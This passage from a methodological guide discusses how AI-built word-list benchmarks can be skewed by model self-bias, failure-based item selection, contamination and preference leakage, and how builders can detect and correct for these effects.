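Each model scored highest on the benchmark it built. The other scores are consistent with one another. GPT-4.1 scored higher than Claude on Gemini's benchmark, Gemini scored higher than Claude on GPT-4.1's, and Gemini scored higher than GPT-4.1 on Claude's. Together these results give the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude, though two of the three gaps are no more than 0.05. A builder with three or more models can make the same comparison with no extra work by ignoring each model's score on the benchmark it built.

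Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. They measured the effect of writing alone by replacing the model's grades with those of a separate automatic metric, and the effect of grading alone by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
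|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grading it | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The researchers conclude that the two biases compound. All three models showed more bias when they wrote the test and graded the answers than when they only wrote the test. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they only graded. The researchers warn that the figures for grading alone come from different texts and are not directly comparable, so it remains unclear how the two biases combine. Those figures are still large enough to show that a model should not grade its own answers, whoever wrote the test.

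Gemini on Kurdish was the exception, with practically no bias (0.005). GPT-4.1 and Claude were still biased towards themselves on Kurdish. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini was trained on more Kurdish text than on Bemba, Aymara or Luo text, and so writes more varied Kurdish. This explanation fits the results for the opposite direction, where the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara and every bias was between −0.15 and 0.14.

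A model that handles a language poorly tends to write in a few patterns of its own, which it then translates better than the other models do. In the extreme case, it repeats the same sequences of words over and over. This happened in about 22% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts, and Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at turning these texts into clean English. Variety helps to reduce the bias. The bias from writing was weaker on the 50 texts least like a model's other texts than on the 50 most similar ones. For GPT-4.1, for example, it was −0.20 on the least similar texts and −0.30 on the most similar.

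Using English does not always prevent bias, though. In a second task, the models wrote prompts for a chatbot and graded its responses. GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 with English, Korean and Bemba prompts. Gemini and Claude showed little or no bias with English and Korean prompts, but with Bemba prompts their biases were −0.39 and −0.18, respectively.

### What probably carries over to word lists

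Neither study tested a word list, so this part is inference from questions and translations.

Style should matter much less, because a single word has no phrasing that could be familiar to a model. The exception is when a model also writes sentences around the words, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for the Arabic–Hebrew pairs, or writes the answer options.

Wrong keys should matter as much as they do for questions, and keys that are too short may matter more. Suppose the key for *allay* accepts only *soothe*. That was the first synonym produced by the model that wrote the key, so the model will probably produce it again in the test. Another model may write "to calm" and lose the mark. In the test of 429 rare words, many marks depended on which synonyms the key accepted. Singh and colleagues reduced the risk by taking the key from a company whose models they did not test.

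Familiarity is also a problem, because a proposer lists words that it produces readily and probably defines those better than words it would never have listed. Other models may share much of this advantage, because they learned from similar text and favour the same words. The list would then inflate every model's score without changing the ranking much. It would still show fairly well which model is better, but it would overestimate how many rare words a model can define.

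It is safer to collect the words first and get the definitions later, from a dictionary or another model, than to ask for both in one prompt. In the translation study, Xu and colleagues got better translations when they asked a model for a text and its translation together than when they asked for the text alone and had the model translate it later. For Gemini on Bemba, the error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. They infer that models asked for both avoided texts they could not translate well. A proposer that has to define each word it lists may likewise avoid words it cannot define, which are the words a vocabulary test most needs.

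Self-bias matters less when the tested models are much weaker than the builder. The three leading models in the translation study ranked three open models in nearly the same way, except that GPT-4.1 favored one of them. A list from a leading model may therefore be good enough for comparing small models, as long as none of them comes from the same company as the builder.

### Items chosen because a model fails them

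Helping to select items can also lower a model's score. Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 items right, and a builder keeps only the 200 that A got wrong. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. B would score 80% if its errors were independent of A's, and 49% if the error correlation were 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine models. In either case, the filter creates a gap of at least 49 points between two equally good models.

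Using both models as filters removes this unfairness between A and B. If the builder keeps every item that either model missed, about 298 items remain at the same correlation, and A and B both score 33%. A third model with the same ability that wasn't used as a filter would usually still score higher than either.

In practice A would score a little above zero, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models failed it. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the scores at its release in early 2025: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1, when chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests. These figures don't isolate the filter's effect, because the questions were also meant to be extremely hard. To measure that effect, the makers would have needed to also test the models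 on a random sample of questions taken before filtering.

Failure filters also keep questions with wrong answer keys, which lower the scores of good models in particular. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. In the three examples it prints, the models all give the same answer, which differs from the key. One question refers to a figure that the dataset does not include. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so the errors are only suspected.

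*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google researchers released on November 24, applies selection by failure to easy questions. The researchers started from seed questions that some model had got wrong. Each had to be simple for people, relatable, and surprising for a leading model to fail. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers expanded each seed into a family of four prompts, 544 in all.

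The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so questions that one model gets wrong are not necessarily hard for other models or for later versions of the same model. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four prompts correctly on every try.

The families could also help measure the effect of selection. A model may have failed a seed question partly through bad luck, which should not carry over to the variants. If the models whose failures supplied the seeds score lower on the seeds than on the variants, and other models do not, the difference is a rough estimate of how much the filter lowered the first group's scores.

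A rival's model leads Google's benchmark with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Google's models would be at a disadvantage if the researchers had collected most of the failures from them. But the rival's model may instead be more reliable, and the ranking alone cannot show which explanation is right. Google will continue to select tasks by failure, because it is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

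The best way to protect a word list is to filter it with models that will not be ranked. If that is impossible, the builder can keep a random set of words that no model has filtered and publish scores on both sets. If one model's score drops much more than the others' between the unfiltered and filtered words, the filter has probably penalised that model.

### Pooling the work of several models

Yuan and colleagues developed a method called SILENCER to remove self-bias when several models each build a benchmark. It makes three corrections to the items and then combines the benchmarks:

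1. Each model sees the topics that all the models have proposed, and draws up its own list from them before writing questions.
2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question, so that no benchmark has a single style.
3. Each model sees all the models' answers to its questions and revises its key.
4. A program pools the benchmarks and takes more items from those whose scores agree best with the scores on the pool. It recalculates the shares until they stop changing.

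The last step needs no human-made benchmark. It assumes that a benchmark with a strong self-bias will rank the models differently than the other benchmarks do. The mathematics results show how much each stage contributed. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the model-built benchmark and their scores on the human-made one.

| Version of the benchmark | Average self-bias | Correlation with the human-made benchmark |
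|---|---|---|
| One model's items, uncorrected | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the three corrections | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Corrected and pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Corrected and pooled in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method cut the average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

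Pooling items from several models accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, including nearly three-quarters of it in mathematics, largely because each model wrote a smaller share of the items. If three models contribute equally, each writes a third of the items and keeps about a third of its advantage. A third of the original self-bias of 0.100 is 0.033, close to the 0.031 measured with three models. With seven models, self-bias fell to 0.008.

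Wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias, but having the models revise their keys reduced that bias less than the earlier breakdown would suggest, because most of the wrong keys remained.

Adjusting the shares is hardly worthwhile with few models. With three, it lowered the self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, because there was too little information for the program to determine which benchmark was biased. Someone building a word list with three proposers can take a third of the words from each.

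A pooled list is still not neutral towards models that did not contribute to it. If the three contributors share some wrong answer keys, all three gain marks that a newcomer loses, across the whole list and not only on their own third. Pooling corrects for preferences that differ between models, but catching wrong keys that all of them accept still requires a dictionary or an expert.

Often there is no human-made list to compare with, which is why the builder turned to models in the first place. A rough test is possible without one. Let models A and B each build half of the list, including the key, and test both on both halves:

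| | Words from A | Words from B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 90% | 80% |
| Model B's score | 82% | 84% |

A leads B by 8 points on its own half and trails by 4 on B's half. The 12-point difference between these results is the sum of the two models' self-biases, which average 6 points. The subtraction cancels out the effect of one half being harder for both models, or of one model being better on both halves. With 200 words in each half, the margin of error on the sum is about 11 points, so a shorter list would reveal only a very large self-bias. The test also cannot detect mistakes that A and B share.

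### What a high correlation can hide

Many researchers argue that self-bias hardly matters in practice, because model-built benchmarks rank models in much the same order as human-made ones. In an early check of rankings in 2024, Deng and colleagues rebuilt their new-word benchmark with a model other than GPT-4 and got much the same order.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Each subject took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. The new questions were harder, but the models' average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.96, and the models ranked in the same order.

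The evidence is weaker than a perfect ranking suggests. Shashidhar and colleagues tested eight models but report only seven data points for this comparison, without explaining the difference. When they compared the scores for each model in each subject (56 pairs), the correlation was only 0.38. The rebuilt test may therefore be good at identifying the best model overall but poor at identifying the best one for anatomy, which is what someone building a list of medical words wants to know.

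The closest case to a word list is in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025). Each item is a sentence about artificial intelligence that breaks off before a technical term, and the score depends on how highly the model ranks the right term among its possible next words. One item stops after "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is *replay*. The researchers took 281 such items from a textbook and had Claude Sonnet 4 write another set. Across six small open models, results on the two sets correlated at 0.91.

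With only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.99. Claude was not one of the six, so the experiment doesn't measure self-bias. It supports the narrower conclusion that a model can write a usable test for other models. Sharma and colleagues got a higher correlation, 0.99, with a program that picks technical terms out of research papers by frequency and uses no language model to write the items.

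Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, also report a figure of 0.91, but theirs is the correlation between two rankings of the models, one from human-written questions and one from multiple-choice questions that several models wrote from the same source texts. With open-ended questions, the correlation fell to 0.61. When a single model wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to 0.92 for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed questions that almost every model answered nearly all of them correctly, so the scores did little to distinguish good models from weak ones.

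A low correlation can come from having too few items as well as from bias. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchMaker, the SILENCER study's main method of generating questions, and compares 21 models' scores on a BenchMaker test with their scores on MMLU-Pro. The correlation was 0.898 with 125 questions per subject and 0.969 with 500. The SILENCER study used 50 questions per subject and found an average correlation of only 0.68 for the same task before any correction. The two studies used different question-writers, so the number of questions may not explain the whole gap.

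A high correlation, for its part, does not rule out self-bias. Suppose five models take a human-made word test and a model-built one:

| Model | Human-made test | Model-built test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 68 |
| 4 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91, the same as Sharma and colleagues found. Yet model 3 has gained eight points and overtaken model 4, the better model. Its relative score has risen from 60 / 60 = 1 to 68 / 61.6 = 1.104. If model 3 built the second test, this is a self-bias of 0.104, almost exactly the average that Yuan and colleagues measured in mathematics.

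When more models are compared, one model's inflated score is harder to see in the correlation between two tests. Suppose 21 models score 50, 51, 52 and so on up to 70 on the human-made test. The model that scored 60 then builds its own test and scores 68 on it, while the others score the same as before. It has now passed seven better models, but the correlation is still 0.96 because it mostly reflects the 20 models that did not help to build the test.

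A benchmark builder who has a human-made test for comparison should therefore look separately at the model that helped. In the five-model example, the other four models score the same on both tests, so model 3 should score about 60 on the second, and its extra eight points are easy to see. The simplest option is to leave any model that proposed words or wrote keys out of the published ranking. If readers need its score, the builder can report it separately, using only words and keys from other sources.

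## Contamination, and the records that let others detect it

Leaving a builder's own model out of the ranking does not make the ranking fair to the other models. A model that had no part in building a list may still have met its items or answers in training, as some models in the SILENCER study had probably met the human-made benchmarks. Such contamination can happen by four routes:

1. The proposer copies words from lists that are already public, and the tested models have trained on those lists too.
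2. The builder sends items and answers to a commercial model, and the company uses them in training.
3. The finished list goes online, and later models train on it.
4. A tested model has trained on text from the model that wrote the answer key or grades the answers.

Contamination needs a narrower definition for words than for questions. Every model has seen the word *allay*, and a model that learned its meaning from a dictionary has the knowledge that a vocabulary test is meant to measure. A contaminated model has knowledge of the test itself, for instance that the answer key for *cub* accepts "bear" but not "lion". *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that searches the web for multiple-choice questions, makes a similar distinction. It flags a question if a web page contains the question with its answer, but not if the page contains only the facts needed to answer it.

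### When the proposer copies an older list

A model can recite a published dataset. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) showed that ChatGPT could print the first lines of CoNLL-2003, a collection of labelled news text, on request. Direct copies seem rare when the prompt asks for new items. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compared 420 model-written questions with three well-known benchmarks and found one word-for-word copy and four questions that shared a template or topic with a published one. *League of LLMs* (2025) compared generated mathematics questions with 9,322 published ones and found an overlap of about 5% in their five-word sequences.

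These measures don't work for single words. Any two good lists of young animals will both have *lamb* and *foal*, so a large overlap doesn't prove copying. Shared mistakes are better evidence. The gender list that Görge and colleagues used as a reference contains the misspellings *mentleman* and *adultor*, and a proposer that produced either one would almost certainly have learned it from that list or a copy. But a model may correct the spelling as it copies, so a list without such mistakes could still be copied.

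Copying can also inflate coverage. That reference list dates from 2018, so GPT-4.1 may have trained on it, and the model's coverage of about 80% may partly reflect memorization. To avoid the same problem with published word ratings, Conde and colleagues suggest using fully open models, ratings the researchers collected themselves, or ratings newer than the model's training data. But outsiders can't always verify when a company's training data ends.

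To test whether a language model copied words from an older list, a builder can have a second model and a person with a dictionary each make a list from the same inclusion rules. If the first model's list overlaps with the older list much more than the person's does, even among words of similar frequency, copying is a likely explanation. The first model may have copied even if the second model's list overlaps just as much, because both may have been trained on the older list.

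### Items sent to a commercial model

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much test data researchers gave OpenAI in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Of 212 papers that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 (42%) used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Those papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, in some cases with the correct labels. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this data went into training. Most of the 90 papers date from before March 2023, when OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT's models with stricter data terms.

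The choice of product still matters. The table below is based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and API documentation, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and consumer terms, as they stood in 2026.

| Service | Does the company train on the builder's text? | A detail that matters to a builder |
|---|---|---|
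| OpenAI's ChatGPT | It may, unless the user opts out | Rating a response can release the whole conversation for training, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI's API | No, unless the customer opts in | Uploaded files and stored evaluations remain until the customer deletes them |
| Google's Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, and human reviewers may read it | In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid terms apply instead |
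| Google's Gemini API, paid | No | Google logs prompts for a limited period to detect misuse |
| Anthropic's Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | The text may stay in training pipelines for up to five years |
| Anthropic's API | No, by default | Sending feedback allows training on the conversation |

A builder who pastes a finished list into a free chat window for a last check may therefore hand over the whole benchmark. Even if a provider doesn't train on the text, storing it leaves a copy outside the builder's control. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic normally deletes API text within 30 days but can keep it for up to two years if its systems flag a violation of its usage policy, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers have agreements that Anthropic will store nothing. Since June 9, 2026, however, Anthropic has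 required 30 days' storage for its strongest models, with exemptions for some of these customers, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps to its terms, but a builder can run a partial test. Before publishing anything, the builder picks half of the words at random and never sends them to a commercial model. If a later model scores clearly higher on the half that was sent, the text probably leaked during construction. After publication, the test can no longer distinguish such a leak from training on the public list.

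### When later models train on the published list

Public benchmarks often end up in training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that one training corpus contains 58.2% of the items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, and that others, such as the Pile, contain around 30%. It also cites evidence that models are especially prone to memorising the answers to factual and lexical tasks, which makes contamination a particular concern for word lists.

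*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure raises a score. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks came with four possible values, and only a private register showed which was correct, so skill could not help a model choose. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two versions, each on the register entries for a different half of the tasks, and repeated each pairing of task and value 64 times. The models scored about 25%, or chance level, on tasks whose entries they had not seen, and between 28% and 36% on tasks whose entries they had seen. The gains ranged from 3.2 to 10.7 points, and their average stayed at 6.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks.

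The private register resembles an answer key that arbitrarily accepts "bear" for *cub* but not "lion", so a leaked word list could plausibly have a similar effect. The size of the gain won't carry over directly, because Singh used a short extra round of training, whereas a published list usually enters a much larger body of text. The gain also varied between models, with one gaining three times as much as the other on the database tasks.

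A common test for contamination compares a model's scores on old items and fresh ones. For a word list, the fresh items are words the builder picks under the same rules after the list is public. The fresh words may simply be harder, so the test should include a model from before the list's release. Suppose a new model scores 84% on the old words and 76% on the fresh ones, and the older model scores 70% and 68%. The new model loses 8 points and the older one 2, so contamination might explain the 6-point difference. With 200 words in each set, the margin of error on that difference can be as large as 12 points, which is more than any effect Singh measured. With 2,000 words in each set, it would be about 4 points.

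Completion tests check whether a model has memorised items. If the builder publishes the list in random order, a tester can give a model the first 20 words and ask for the next one. A model that has never seen the file has almost no chance of guessing correctly, though it might if the list were alphabetical. Other completion tests need a baseline because models can sometimes succeed without having memorised the items. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could recall key words from four published psychological questionnaires. Even models near the bottom of the ranking succeeded between 16% and 41% of the time, depending on the questionnaire, and some of them may have been contaminated too.

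A model that fails a completion test may still have trained on the test items. Balloccu and colleagues give two reasons. Some companies block outputs that closely repeat training text, and a model can benefit from an item without memorising it word for word. Translation can also hide contamination. If a model trained on an English list, a search of its training data for the Hindi translation would find nothing.

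### Detectors for contamination

Researchers have also developed statistical detectors, which look for traces of a dataset in a model's probabilities or outputs. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

Each detector failed in a different way. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect data with similar data the model was not trained on. It wrongly flagged parts of two benchmarks as training data for the open model OLMo 2, probably because the comparison data differed in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text. It was right in 12 of 32 cases when it had 2,000 documents to learn from, and in 23 when it had nearly the full collections. GSM8K had too few test questions for this method, and a typical word list is smaller still.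 CoDeC, which measures whether examples from a dataset help the model predict the rest, gave almost the same scores to parts the model had trained on and parts it had not. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such detectors can't yet replace openness about training data.

A newer detector needs only a model's outputs. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, asked models to predict the next token of a text, with and without other texts from the same dataset placed before it. The extra text tends to help with unfamiliar material and interfere with memorised material. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average score of 0.952, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

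The method did much worse on five leading models accessed through APIs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as chat assistants instead of continuing the text, so their results were meaningless. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had probably seen scored close to new ones from 2026. MMLU, which has been public for years, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five. A negative result for a leading model is therefore very weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated. The method also needs running text, which a word list lacks.

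Even a correct finding of no contamination can become outdated, because the next web crawl may pick up the list. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors record what they looked for, what access they had to the model, how often their detector raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training.

### Preference leakage

A model can also have an advantage on a list it has never seen. Developers often train models on text from other models. If one of those other models later grades the test, it may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

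In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The two copies, or students, then answered benchmark questions, and both teachers judged which student's answer was better. The preference leakage score starts with this figure for each student:

(win rate from its own teacher − mean win rate from both teachers) / mean win rate from both teachers

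The score is the average of the two figures. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. A score of zero means the judges show no preference for their own students.

The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the data generator and the judge | Score |
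|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had itself trained on the judge's answers, to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| As above, but with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Two models from one series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Two series from one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

When the students are about equally good, a score of 19.3% means the two judges' win rates for a student differ by about 19 points. With a score of 2.8%, they differ by about 3 points, and chance may explain much of that. The effect also depends on the companies involved. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers, the score for the Mistral students was −0.1%, so there was no sign of bias.

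These scores come from judgements of longer answers, not from word lists. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, so it should matter less when a program compares answers with a fixed key. But a student may also learn the synonyms its teacher tends to use. If the teacher wrote the key, the student would gain marks even when a program does the grading. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they did have another model reword the students' answers. This lowered the score from 17.5% to 11.2% for one pair of teachers but only from 18.8% to 18.2% for another.

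A builder can check for leakage by having a second model, from another company, grade the same answers or write a second key, and seeing whether one tested model's score changes much more than the others'. If nothing changes, leakage is still possible, because the tested model may have trained on text from both companies. Asking the grader whether it recognises a student's answers is no use, because the judges in the study did little better than guessing.

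### Safeguards before release

A builder can publish most of a list and keep a random part private. Since the split is random, a model that does much better on the public words has probably seen them. If each part has 200 words, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. A milder option is to publish the words without the answer key, as WinoGrande, a larger set of pronoun puzzles, did with its test labels.

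Private words are not completely safe. Testing a commercial model sends them to the company, so the data terms matter again. Other people may also produce the same words independently. Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, had models write medical exam questions from public descriptions alone. Some of these closely resembled questions that GPT-4o wrote using the exam board's confidential guidelines and sample items. Given a public rule such as "names the young of an animal", almost any model would produce many of the private words.

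*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests marker strings, unique sequences of characters that the builder puts in the published file. A developer can search for the string and remove the file from the training data, and a tester can check whether a model reproduces the string. If someone copies only the words into a blog post, the copy won't contain the string, so a model may have been trained on the list even if it can't reproduce the string.

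Dated versions of a word list show which words were public when a model came out. They are most useful with open models, because weights downloaded before the list existed can't have been trained on it. Running an open model locally also keeps the items away from commercial providers during construction, and lets the builder repeat the runs years later, when a commercial model might have been withdrawn. The local model can still copy older lists, and later models can still train on the new one.

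### A provenance record for one word

With a provenance record, readers can check where each word came from instead of relying on the builder's summary. The study of 429 rare words released its dictionary and frequency checks word by word, but a full record also covers the proposers, the votes and the review. Here is an invented entry for *leveret*:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| List version | 1.0, December 1, 2026, public part |
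| Proposers | Model A (version of September 14, 2026), run 9 of 15; no other source |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt 3, "young wild mammals", saved in full; temperature 1, no filters; exclusion list of 41 words, all from Model A |
| Data terms | Paid API, no training by default; copy of the terms saved on October 2, 2026 |
| External checks | In WordNet 3.0, as a young hare; in none of three older lists of young animals |
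| Answer key | "hare", from a dictionary |
| Checkers' votes | Model C accepts; Model D rejects ("a small hare of any age") |
| Reviewer's first verdict, without the votes | Accept |
| Reviewer's final decision and reason | Accept. "A hare in its first year. Model D is wrong. Do not accept 'rabbit'." |

If the builder also publishes each model's result on each word, readers can recompute the scores without the words that a tested model contributed. Suppose that a list has 300 words and that Models A and B both helped to build it:

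| Source of the words | Words | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 100 | 92 | 78 |
| Model B only | 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Both models | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Dictionary or expert only | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Whole list | 300 | 254 (84.7%) | 248 (82.7%) |

Model A leads by two points on the whole list. Without the 100 words that only Model A proposed, it scores 81% and Model B scores 85%. That comparison still favours Model B, because it includes the 80 words that only Model B proposed. Without those words as well, both models score 102 out of 120, or 85%. Model A's lead is gone, but the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the result does not prove that the models are equally good.

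A word that Model A proposed should stay if any other source also proposed it, because the fairer list is the one that would exist if Model A had not been used. Removing every word that Model A proposed, including those that Model B also found, would leave 110 words. Model A would score 74% on these and Model B 81%, partly because Model A had not proposed any of them.

For this reason the record has to include the exclusion lists and name every source that proposed a word, not just the first. If Model B's prompt told it to avoid Model A's words, Model B could not have proposed them, and the record would wrongly list Model A as their only source. Each proposer should therefore get an exclusion list of only its own words. Likewise, readers can drop items whose answer key a tested model wrote.

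For private words, the builder can publish a hash of each record, a short code computed from the text. When the builder later releases the record, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nothing has changed. The builder needs to add a long random string to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could find the word by trying every entry in a dictionary until the codes match.
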